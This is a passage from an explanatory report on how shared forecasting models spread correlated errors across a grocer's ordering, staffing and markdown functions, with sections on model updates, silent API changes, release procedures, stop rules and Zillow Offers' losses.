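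Separate models are also likely to be less accurate than one that learns from all the data. At ρ = 0.5, four separate models give a smaller total error than a shared one only if each model's typical error is less than 26% larger than the shared model's. In the snack study, the machine-learning model without the retailer's data had 27% more error than the one with it. A firm that gave up equally useful data to get separate models would have about the same total error as with a shared model.

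Error in the total is only part of the problem, because functions also have to match one another. For two functions, the variance of the total is 2σ²(1 + ρ), and the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ). These always add up to 4σ², so lowering the correlation turns error in the total into mismatch between the functions without removing any error. If the warehouse rota and the lorry bookings come from one forecast, both may be too high, but every lorry has a crew to load it. With independent forecasts, there are too few workers for the lorries on some days and too many on others.

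So functions should share a number if they have to match, but not if one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Basing the rota on the stores' actual orders, where these arrive in time, would work better still, because orders determine the workload. In the first grocery example, that would have put 120 people on shift in the first week and 100 in the second.

### How similar different models' errors are

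One can read ρ as the share of the error variance that comes from what the models have in common. A second model trained on the same sales record inherits the record's gaps and mislabelled promotions, so it may help less than an independent model would.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained six ordinary models, including linear regression, a random forest and neural networks, to predict house prices from the same data. Errors were positively correlated between every pair of models, and strongly so between similar methods. They then trained eight versions of one method, each missing a different input. Versions missing only a minor input, such as the age of the housing, still had strongly correlated errors. The correlation weakened only when a version lacked an important input such as location, which would probably make the model less accurate.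 This is probably the closest evidence for demand forecasts, although it concerns house prices.

Most recent measurements concern language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared small models on questions about common misconceptions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers on an easy mix of questions and a harder set. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had three older models forecast 568 real events. The last column below shows the formula's result for each correlation, to give a sense of scale.

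| Models compared | Error correlation | Total error of four functions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 3.5σ |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 3.0σ |
| 15 models, easy questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 3.1σ |
| 15 models, hard questions (Chen) | 0.38 | 2.9σ |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (Spiro) | 0.77 | 3.6σ |

The 0.77 overstates how far the three models share mistakes. Two people who correctly give a coin a 50% chance of heads will miss by the same amount in the same direction on every toss, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither has made a mistake. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such measurement depends on what we assume independent models would do, and on which models and questions we pick. The distinction matters less to a grocer than to a researcher,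 because if an unforeseeable heatwave empties the shelves, the loss is real and a second model would not have prevented it.

As models improve, it may become harder to find ones that make independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. Training is one possible reason. Begin and colleagues found that tuning a model on people's preferred answers raised the correlation between its copies from 0.56 to 0.80.

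An average correlation can also understate the chance that everything fails together. In a larger test by Chen, all 67 models got the same 5.2% of maths problems wrong, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations gave 2.3%. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 5.2% represents only 17 of 330 problems. Still, an operator who sets reserves using ρ and a bell curve should expect the worst weeks to be worse than calculated.

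### What a second model is still worth

Combining models can reduce errors even when their failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A grocer could create the same problem by asking two teams to forecast "demand" without saying whether marked-down bread counts.

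Other results are more modest. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models based on how differently the models construct text. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

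All three studies combined several outputs into one. Combining forecasts reduces σ, but if the grocer sends the combined forecast to every function, ρ between the functions is still 1. The benefit of averaging is also limited. An average of n forecasts with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so it is as accurate as an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. At ρ = 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies cannot raise that number above 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

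A weak forecast can therefore be more useful to add than a strong one, as the review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also concludes. Suppose the main forecast typically misses by ten cases. Averaging it with a second that also misses by ten, and whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with the first's, reduces the typical miss to only 9.7. Averaging it with a cruder forecast that misses by 14, but whose errors are independent, reduces it to 8.6. Before paying for a second model, the grocer should run it on a past year and correlate its errors with the first model's. In *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) screened the best combination from a large forecasting competition in a similar way. They dropped methods that were inaccurate or had highly correlated errors, and the simpler combination did almost as well.

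### Monoculture without a crisis

The usual worry about algorithmic monoculture, where everyone relies on one algorithm, is that an unexpected shock will make them all fail at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can also do harm in ordinary conditions. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluators or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

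If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second has to take the second name on the list. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it would often have had a different first choice, and the theorem's first condition is that this person is better on average than the second name on a shared list. The second condition is that the second firm does better when the first ranks less accurately, because a good candidate is more likely to be left. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt, although both would hire better people on average if neither did.

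The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. A sufficiently accurate algorithm still beats the human evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. The theorem also depends on firms competing for the same candidates. A grocer's ordering, staffing and markdown decisions don't compete in that way, so the variance formula is the stronger argument for a grocer. But two of the grocer's regional buyers would face the hiring firms' problem if they picked from one ranked list of small suppliers, each able to serve only one region.

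### Independent data and a reference forecast

Since much of the correlation comes from shared inputs, new data may help more than a new algorithm. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) makes this argument for teams of language-model forecasters. If each document contributes its own error, giving the agents different documents lowers the error of their average. The benefit is smaller if the agents share a model, but it disappears only if their private errors are perfectly correlated.

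In the grocery chain, independent data would be most useful in the markdown software, which missed the first surplus because it used the same faulty forecast as the ordering software. The previous week's actual sales would have revealed the 20,000 unwanted cases immediately, and a small discount might have been enough to clear them.

The drawback of decoupling appears in December, when the ordering software builds up stock for Christmas. The markdown software compares that stock with an ordinary week's sales, so the chain discounts goods it has just bought to sell at full price. When the two functions disagree, a sensible rule is to let the markdown software make small discounts on its own and send large disagreements to a person.

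A simple reference forecast can instead limit the main forecast for every decision that uses it. For bread, the reference might be sales on the same weekday last year, and the software could lower any forecast more than 35 cases above the reference to that limit. With a reference of 100, the limit is 135, which equals the highest genuine demand in three years. The software would cut a faulty forecast of 1,000 to 135, which keeps bread orders within the loss limit of 50 cases above normal. Unlike a cap on orders, this also protects the bakery rota, because the bakery would be staffed for at most 35 excess cases instead of 70.

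The reference can be simple, and it may be no less accurate than the model. In the snack study, the old statistical method had a smaller total error than machine learning on the same data, and a third of the bias. But the reference must come from outside the loop. A reference based on last week's sales would rise with the markdown sales and raise the limit too. An outside reference can still be wrong. If last year's figure is ten cases too high, a faulty forecast can reach 145 and orders can rise 54 above normal, so the separate cap on orders is still worth keeping. And if a competitor closes and demand really rises to 170, the forecast will stay at 135 until somebody changes the limit.

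### Buffers of stock, time and capacity

A buffer can keep an error in one function from disturbing the next for a while. The cheapest buffer is sometimes a delay. In the first grocery example, the warehouse lacked the labor to handle 10,000 cases in the first week and had the same amount of spare labor in the second. Moving those cases to the second week would avoid both overtime and idle workers. The stores can wait because the extra cases were for a rise in demand that never came. The ordering software must count the delayed cases as on order, or it will order them again.

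Spare capacity costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose ten extra workers cost £6,000 a week, and overtime for the same work costs £9,000. The extra workers are cheaper only if the warehouse needs them more than two weeks in three. If peaks are rarer, overtime is better, provided enough people will work it.

Safety stock suits tinned tomatoes better than bread, which spoils quickly. It absorbs random error well, but a lasting bias uses up part of it. With L = 2, a forecast that is always ten cases too low leaves the store with 20 cases fewer than it intended, so a safety stock of 30 cases shrinks to ten. Weisz and colleagues recommend safety stock, manual overrides or specialised models for slow-selling and volatile products, whose forecasts remained poor even with the retailer's data.

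Functions that share a forecast need a larger pooled buffer. If four functions each hold a reserve of 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each function's error, they hold 8σ in total. They could instead pool their reserves, for example by training 20 agency workers to help wherever they are needed. To cover two standard deviations of the total error, the pooled reserve would have to be 4σ if the errors were independent and 6.3σ if each pair had a correlation of 0.5. But when one forecast drives all four functions, they all need help on the same day, and the pooled reserve has to be the full 8σ.

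### Breaking the loop

Removing one link ends a feedback loop, while buffers and limits leave it in place. In the original bread loop, the easiest link to remove is the one from markdown sales to the next forecast. The tills record the price of every sale, so the grocer can leave out marked-down sales when it updates the forecast. The loop gain then drops from 0.48 to 0 and the multiplier from 1.92 to 1, so a fault of ten cases stays at ten.

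The change matters more when the loop is stronger. With an ordering gain of 2.0, it keeps the same fault from growing to 50 cases and triggers the CUSUM alarm on day 11 instead of day 17.

Excluding every marked-down sale makes the forecast slightly too low, because some of those customers would otherwise have paid full price. If one in four would have, a quarter of the excluded sales belong in the sales record. The grocer can estimate this share in a small trial and add that portion back to the record. It should also keep the excluded sales in a separate table, because the markdown software needs them and they are the best evidence of how customers respond to a lower price.

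Filtering won't work for the shelf-space loop. Bread that sells because it has more shelf space sells at full price, so the grocer can't tell those sales from others on the receipts. If the grocer breaks only the markdown loop, the shelf-space loop still multiplies a lasting error by 2.5. The grocer has to cut a different link, for example by setting shelf space from last year's sales, and accept that a newly popular loaf will wait longer for more space.

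Filtering also doesn't help when the forecast is too low, because the missing sales were never recorded. The grocer then has to estimate what customers would have bought, as Picnic does for closed delivery slots, or hold enough stock in some stores to find out. Forecasting only from the randomly chosen stores described earlier would break every loop at once. With ten such stores a day and a typical error of ten cases in each, their average is accurate to about three cases. But this method would discard the other stores' data about their own customers, so it is better to use the average to correct the overall level of the forecast than to replace the forecast.

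The designs deal with different routes, and most systems will need more than one.

| Design | Fan-out | Chain | Loop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared demand data | No protection from a shared model's error | Reduces growth from stage to stage | No effect | Confidentiality risks and legal agreements |
| Separate models on the same data | Helps a little | Can add mismatch between stages | Still learns from the distorted record | Duplicate upkeep and contradictory plans |
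| Independent data source | Helps if the errors really differ | Lets a later function catch an earlier one's mistake | Helps if the data come from outside the loop | Data collection and contradictory plans |
| Limit from a reference forecast | Limits the error in every function | Limits what enters the chain, not its growth | Limits growth if the reference is outside the loop | Blocks some real changes |
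| Stock, time or spare capacity | Works, but all functions need it at once | Works best, between neighbouring functions | Absorbs the effects without removing the cause | Spoilage, slower service and idle capacity |
| Removing a link from the loop | No effect | No effect | Stops the error from feeding itself | Lost information and slower adaptation |

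## Updating and retraining models that others depend on

The grocer will eventually want to replace the forecasting model, because customers change and better models appear. A new forecast that is more accurate on past sales can still lead to worse decisions. One cause is an outdated correction, such as the rota team's habit of dividing a high forecast by 1.1. But decisions can stay worse even after every function has adjusted to the new forecast.

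### When a better forecast leads to worse decisions

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, called this a self-defeating improvement. They studied systems in which one machine-learning model uses another's output, and split the downstream model's avoidable loss into three parts:

avoidable loss = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error

An upgrade that makes an upstream model more accurate can still increase any of three parts of a downstream model's loss. Upstream error is the loss that even the best possible downstream model would have, because the upstream output leaves out information needed for the downstream task. Downstream approximation error is the further loss from using a model that can represent only certain rules, such as straight lines. Downstream estimation error is the further loss from learning the rule from limited data.

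Suppose a store runs a promotion one day in ten, and sells 200 cases of bread on those days and 100 on the others. The ordering software's only input is the forecast, which it multiplies by a number learned from past sales.

| Forecast | Ordinary day | Promotion day | Average forecast miss | Average order miss after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 160 | 22 | 0 |
| New A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
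| New B | 100 | 180 | 2 | 2 |

The old forecast is always a fifth too low, so multiplying it by 1.25 gives perfect orders. Forecast A is right nine days out of ten, but it leaves upstream error because it is the same every day, so no rule based on it could be right on both ordinary and promotion days. Forecast B distinguishes promotion days, but approximation error remains because no single multiplier suits both kinds of day. With a multiplier of 1, the store is 20 cases short on promotion days, and with 1.11 it orders 11 cases too many on ordinary days.

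The grocer could let the software learn a separate multiplier for high forecasts, which removes the approximation error but adds estimation error. If daily demand also varies randomly by about 20%, a single multiplier learned from 100 days of sales is typically off by 2%, or four cases on a promotion day. Only ten of those days had promotions, so the separate multiplier is typically off by 6%, or 13 cases.

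A function that combines two forecasts can also become less accurate when one of them improves. In the earlier example, averaging the main forecast with a cruder but independent one gave a typical miss of 8.6 cases. If an upgrade makes the cruder forecast as accurate as the main one but gives their errors a 0.9 correlation, the average's typical miss rises to 9.7 cases. Wu and colleagues call this upstream compatibility error.

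Their experiment used software that a self-driving car might have. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, which gives the point's distance. Other models, the detectors, use these estimates to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues first trained the camera model to minimise its error in distance, then trained a new version to minimise its error in the shift itself. The new version's average error in the shift was 1.21, down from 1.28. They retrained the detectors on each version's output and scored them from 0 to 100.

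| Detector | With old camera model | With new camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained on nearby people only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained on nearby people only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

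Near objects shift a lot and distant ones only slightly, so the new version improved on near points and got worse beyond 20 metres. Most of the cars were relatively far away, so Wu and colleagues attribute the lower car scores to upstream error. (Drops of about one point could also be partly luck in training.)

The pedestrian result is more surprising because the scores covered only people within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this seems to have made Point-RCNN worse at detecting nearby ones. When the training data included only nearby pedestrians, both detectors did better with the new camera model than with the old one. Even so, finding and fixing this problem in a second model only returned Point-RCNN to roughly its original score, at 34.20 compared with 34.42.

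### New errors on cases the old model got right

Average accuracy also doesn't show which predictions a new model gets wrong. Suppose the old bread forecast was within ten cases of actual sales on 800 of 1,000 store-days, and the new one is that close on 850. The new model may have fixed 100 bad forecasts and spoiled 50 good ones.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, here 750 out of 800, or 94%. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, here 100 out of 150, or 67%. The remaining 50 errors are new, so nobody downstream has learned to expect them.

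Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when the data haven't changed. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on the same data with different random seeds. The two models were equally accurate, at about 70%, but the second was wrong on 5.5% of the cases the first got right, and 22% of its errors were ones the first hadn't made.

They also simulated a company that catches fraudulent receipts by looking for misspelt names, such as "Nlke" for "Nike". They retrained its character-recognition model on five times as much data, after swapping a quarter of the labels between certain lookalike characters. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but the calculated chance of missing "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%.

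Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) found the same problem in language models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, they had successive versions of several models grade how well a text answers a search query. On one set of queries, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39% to 45% under another. The same update can therefore help one downstream function and harm another. An update to Gemini Flash Lite improved agreement overall, but the new version wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases the old one had graded correctly.

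It would help to know in advance which cases a model will start getting wrong after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs on updates to openly available models. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer helped more often. No sign worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

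Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest cases back to the old model. The grocer could similarly keep the old forecast for products where the two models' forecasts differ most, but it would have to keep running both models.

### Hosted models that change without notice

All this assumes that the operator knows about the update. Many firms use language models that a provider runs on its own computers, and the provider can change the model, its instructions or the equipment at any time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 such services every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible first word or word fragment of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers compared averages over 24 checks with averages over the next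 24.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Thirty-four affected openly available models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change, though two replied that they could not share details. Checking a service hourly costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace return the token probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for services that return only an answer. Neither method shows whether a change matters to the user, so an alarm should trigger the user's own tests.

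The best-known example of a silent update is doubtful because, according to Chauvin and colleagues, the study behind it explicitly compared different versions of the model. The study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months of 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this finding and describes the drop as happening without a version change. A better example comes from Anthropic's 2025 account of its own faults. According to Chishti and colleagues' summary, these included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one model.

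Users can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version instead of a general name, which may later point to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that all nine providers they examined offer versioned names, but only five document how to pin a version, and only two list which version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. Users who request a dated version still have to trust the provider, because none of the nine lets an outsider verify which model is answering.

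### Retraining on data the models have changed

When the grocer retrains its own model, the new training data include the old model's effects. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this problem in medicine using records of 130,000 critical-care admissions in two hospital systems. When a warning saves a patient, it looks like a false alarm in the record, so the next model learns to underestimate the danger of that patient's symptoms.

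In the first case, the hospital retrains a model that predicts deaths, each time setting it to catch 90% of them. When acting on the warnings saved just 5% of the patients the model had correctly flagged, one retraining cut specificity, the share of surviving patients who don't trigger an alarm, from 0.44 to 0.27. Out of 1,000 survivors, 730 would then trigger a false alarm instead of 560.

In the second case, the hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury and later trains a new one to predict deaths. Preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths, so the first model's use alters the records the new model learns from, even though nobody has used the new model yet. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when the first model's warnings prevented 5% of the injuries they correctly predicted, and to 0.54 when they prevented 50%.

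In the third case, both models are in use at once. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which can make the other model's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of warnings, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

*Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published losses as 9–39% of specificity in the first case, 8–15% in the second, and 1–28% of effective accuracy in the third. These figures match the preprint. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a 39% loss, which is the worst result in the published range rather than a typical one.

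Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the warnings saved 5% of correctly flagged patients, and to 0.41 when they saved 50%. The loss therefore grew from 0.12 to 0.19 when ten times as many patients were saved, although Vaid and colleagues describe it as directly proportional to the model's use and usefulness. Part of the loss may be explained by another assumption in the main simulations, that 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive die because staff neglect them. Those deaths are very hard to predict, so the model must raise many more alarms to catch 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include the deaths from neglect.

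One remedy gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for that patient, but the model relied too heavily on this input and performed worse on later patients. The other removed patients whose predictions staff had acted on from the training data, which left fewer examples of the patients most at risk. After retraining, the remedies mostly restored a measure of how well the model finds rare outcomes, but not its specificity. In the second case, neither remedy made a noticeable difference when the first model had prevented many deaths.

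Both remedies also require a record of which predictions staff acted on. Without one, the hospital might have to discard the data on every patient the model had flagged. Leaving the model unchanged is unsafe because patients and treatments change. ACP Internist reports advice to simulate each model's updating strategy at every site before using it there.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says the findings apply equally outside health care. The mechanism also applies there, but the percentages depend on how often acting on a prediction changes the outcome. The grocer can check each retrained model against sales in the randomly chosen stores that don't use the forecast.

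### Releasing a new version

A release procedure for the bread forecast could have six steps.

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze versions | Unannounced changes that would confuse the test | Changes inside a hosted service |
| Compare old and new outputs case by case | New errors behind a better average | Customers' responses to different decisions |
| Run the new model in parallel | Missing data, late forecasts and recent shifts | Feedback loops, because nobody acts on the new output |
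| Retrain functions in dependency order | Self-defeating improvements and outdated corrections | Links missing from the map |
| Release to part of the operation | Loops and customers' reactions | Effects on shared stock and staff |
| Keep a way back | Nothing, but it limits the damage from what the other steps missed | Stock and records that the new model has already changed |

Freezing means recording the exact version of the forecasting model, its training data and every function that uses the model, then allowing no other changes during the test. Otherwise, nobody can tell which change caused a result. Improvements that work separately may also add little when combined. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that combining several components in a search system produced only 28% of the sum of their separate gains, although the components compared were not an exact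 match.

To compare versions of a language-model system, *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets of test cases: a permanent set that keeps results comparable between versions, and a fresh set that reflects recent shifts. It also proposes measuring how often the decision changes between versions. The grocer can run the old and new forecasts through copies of the downstream functions and list every order that changes by more than, say, 20 cases. Some changes will be improvements, so somebody has to read the list. Retraining the old model with a new random seed and repeating the comparison shows how many orders change because of randomness in training alone.

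In a parallel run, the new model makes live forecasts while the old one still drives every decision. A feedback loop biases this comparison in favour of the old model. In the bread loop with a gain of 0.8, the old forecast's ten-case error grows to 50 cases but still appears to be ten, because markdowns add 40 cases to recorded sales. A new forecast that is exactly right appears to miss by 40 cases. The grocer should therefore score both models on the randomly chosen stores.

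The parallel run also produces the examples needed to retrain the downstream functions. The grocer should retrain them in the order of the map, starting with those closest to the forecast. If the markdown software were retrained before the ordering software, it would learn from stock levels that are about to change. A loop has no natural starting point, so the grocer can hold the forecast fixed, retrain the other functions in turn, and repeat until their outputs settle. Any manual correction, such as dividing by 1.1, needs review at the same time.

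If a function's costs are still higher after retraining, the fix depends on which of the three kinds of error is responsible. A more flexible rule reduces approximation error, and more or better-chosen training data reduce estimation error. If neither helps, the new forecast probably lacks information that the old one provided, and the function may have to keep using the old forecast.

### Why a partial release can mislead

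The next step is to use the new version in some stores and compare them with the rest. Like the simulated tests, the trial should last long enough for the slowest loop to repeat several times. But the comparison works only if neither group of stores affects the other.

Suppose a grocer's 100 stores share a warehouse that can ship 100,000 cases a week. Customers would buy 1,050 cases a week in each store, but the old forecast is slightly low, so each store orders 1,000. The grocer gives 50 stores a new forecast, and they order 1,100 each. Total orders come to 105,000, so the warehouse fills about 95% of every order.

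| Situation | Sales per store with new forecast | Sales per store with old forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | – | 1,000 |
| Trial in half the stores | 1,048 | 952 |
| Full release | 1,000 | – |

The new forecast appears to raise sales by 10% in the trial only because the test stores take bread from the others. After a full release, every store is back at 1,000.

Testing a new model on one group and comparing it with another can mislead when the two groups share staff or other resources. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes a hospital simulation in which staff can help only a fixed number of the highest-risk patients each day. If a new model scored half of the patients and tended to give higher scores, its patients would take staff time from the rest, and the comparison could overstate the model's benefit. Sharing can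 also hide a benefit. If a retailer tries a new forecasting model in some stores and the better forecasts reduce overtime at a shared warehouse, every store gets its deliveries sooner, and the two groups of stores look alike.

One remedy is to reserve half the warehouse's capacity for each group of stores. The test stores would receive 1,000 cases each despite ordering 1,100, and the trial would correctly show no gain. Another is to switch a whole warehouse and all its stores together, but a grocer with three warehouses then has only three units to compare, however many stores they serve. Alternating the old and new versions by week gives more comparisons, but it suits bread better than tinned tomatoes, because tins ordered under one version are still on the shelves after the switch. Even then, the two versions need to learn from separate sales data during the trial, or each will absorb the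 other's effects.

### Keeping a way back

If the ordering software has retrained on the new forecast, the grocer must restore the old ordering software along with the old forecast. The grocer needs to keep the old versions together and practise restoring them before the release. Restoring the software leaves any surplus in the stores, so the next orders will dip, as they did when the grocer corrected the first faulty forecast. If the grocer labels each day's sales with the version in use, it can leave out the affected days when the model next retrains.

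The provider of a hosted model decides how long an old version remains available. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. A grocer that depends on a hosted version should therefore know its retirement date and have a tested replacement before then.

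## Stopping the automation and keeping people in charge

Keeping an old version ready helps only if somebody decides to use it. That decision is hard when results are bad, because customers' behavior may really have changed and every team can find a reason to wait. A stop rule sets in advance what staff measure, the limit, who or what acts when the measure passes the limit, which fallback takes over, and how the automation restarts. A fallback is a simpler rule or manual procedure used when nobody trusts the model's output.

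### Setting a limit that allows for the pipeline

The cap described earlier limits a store's bread orders to 45 cases above normal on any one day, but a fault can hold them there for weeks, so the stop rule needs a running total. Forecast error is a poor measure because markdown sales hide part of it. The surplus bread that staff mark down or give away is better, since they can count it without using the forecast. (A forecast that is too low needs a second limit, such as the number of hours that shelves stand empty.)

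Suppose a store can afford to lose 300 cases in one incident. The bakery needs two days' notice, so two more deliveries will arrive after the software stops. Staff count the surplus once a day, which can let another day's surplus through before anybody sees that the total has passed the limit, and the manager takes a day to decide. That makes four days at up to 45 cases, or 180 cases. The limit therefore has to be 120 cases instead of 300:

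limit = affordable loss − worst daily loss × (days between checks + days to decide + lead time in days)

An automatic stop removes the one-day wait for a decision, so the grocer can raise the limit to 165, which makes false stops rarer. If the bakery needed five days' notice, 315 cases could arrive after the store passed the limit, and no limit would be low enough. The grocer would have to tighten the cap or negotiate the right to cancel orders.

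The measure that triggers a stop also has to be up to date. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. In the opening minutes of 24 August 2015, the index still used the previous day's prices for some shares, according to the regulator's report reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. It probably fell less than products that tracked live prices, and trading continued. A grocer would make the same mistake by assuming that a store has no surplus when it has not sent its figures.

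| Part of the rule | Choice for bread |
|---|---|
| Measure | Surplus above the usual amount in each store over seven days, with missing reports flagged |
| Limit | 120 cases |
| Who acts | The duty manager, or the software itself if the manager has not answered within a day |
| Fallback | Last year's sales on the same weekday, for orders, staffing and lorries together |
| Restart | The cause is known, and the repaired forecast has been accurate for two weeks without driving any decisions |

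The functions have to switch to the fallback together, or the bakery would keep hiring staff based on the faulty forecast. The fallback also has to handle the full volume of orders. If 100 stores each sell 5,000 products and a person needs 30 seconds to set an order, one round of manual orders takes more than 4,000 hours. Software should therefore apply the simple rule, and people should check only the exceptions.

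### Zillow Offers

Stopping a business that relies on forecasts can still leave large losses, as the US property website Zillow found. From 2018, its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, relying on forecasts of prices three to six months ahead. On Zillow Group's earnings call (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the company had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Its results went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth, a swing of about 12 percentage points. On a $350,000 home, the target allowed a profit or loss of up to $7,000, but results went from a profit of about $20,000 to an expected loss of about $21,000.

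The first result outside the band was an unexpectedly large profit, because house prices had risen faster than forecast. After that strong first quarter, Zillow decided to buy more quickly. Price growth then slowed sharply, leaving the forecasts too high. Fortune (2021) reported Bank of America data showing that growth in the number of homes sold for $250,000–500,000 fell from 48% in May to about 3%. A stop rule that treated a large unexpected profit as a forecasting failure would have been triggered while Zillow was still speeding up its buying. But executives described the band as a target they publicly held themselves to, rather than a limit that would pause buying.

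Zillow paused new purchases in mid-October and announced the closure on 2 November. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240–265 million, mainly on homes it had not yet bought, most of which were under contract by the end of September. Almost half of the expected losses on homes therefore came from purchases that the pause could not prevent. Zillow also expected its stock of homes to keep growing until the end of the year.

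Besides making forecast errors, Zillow bought homes faster than it could renovate and resell them. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*. The homes business took in $1.2 billion, below the $1.45 billion midpoint of Zillow's forecast range, and the company attributed the shortfall mainly to a lack of renovation and resale capacity. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) reported that Zillow had also given capacity as the reason for the October pause. The two problems made each other worse, because a home that waits longer for a builder is exposed to price changes for longer, and faster buying lengthens the wait. Redfin, a competitor, limited its purchases when it lacked the capacity to renovate, RealTrends (2021) reported, although its preparation time still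 rose from 28 days to 37.

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its forecasts have no bias, because owners know more about their homes than it does. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 15% of owners accept the high offers and 5% accept the low ones, one owner in ten accepts overall, which is roughly the share that Zillow reported. But three quarters of the homes the company buys come from the high offers, so it overpays by 2.5% on average, which alone would use up the whole band. These acceptance rates are invented, and Zillow's actual rates for high and low offers may have differed less.

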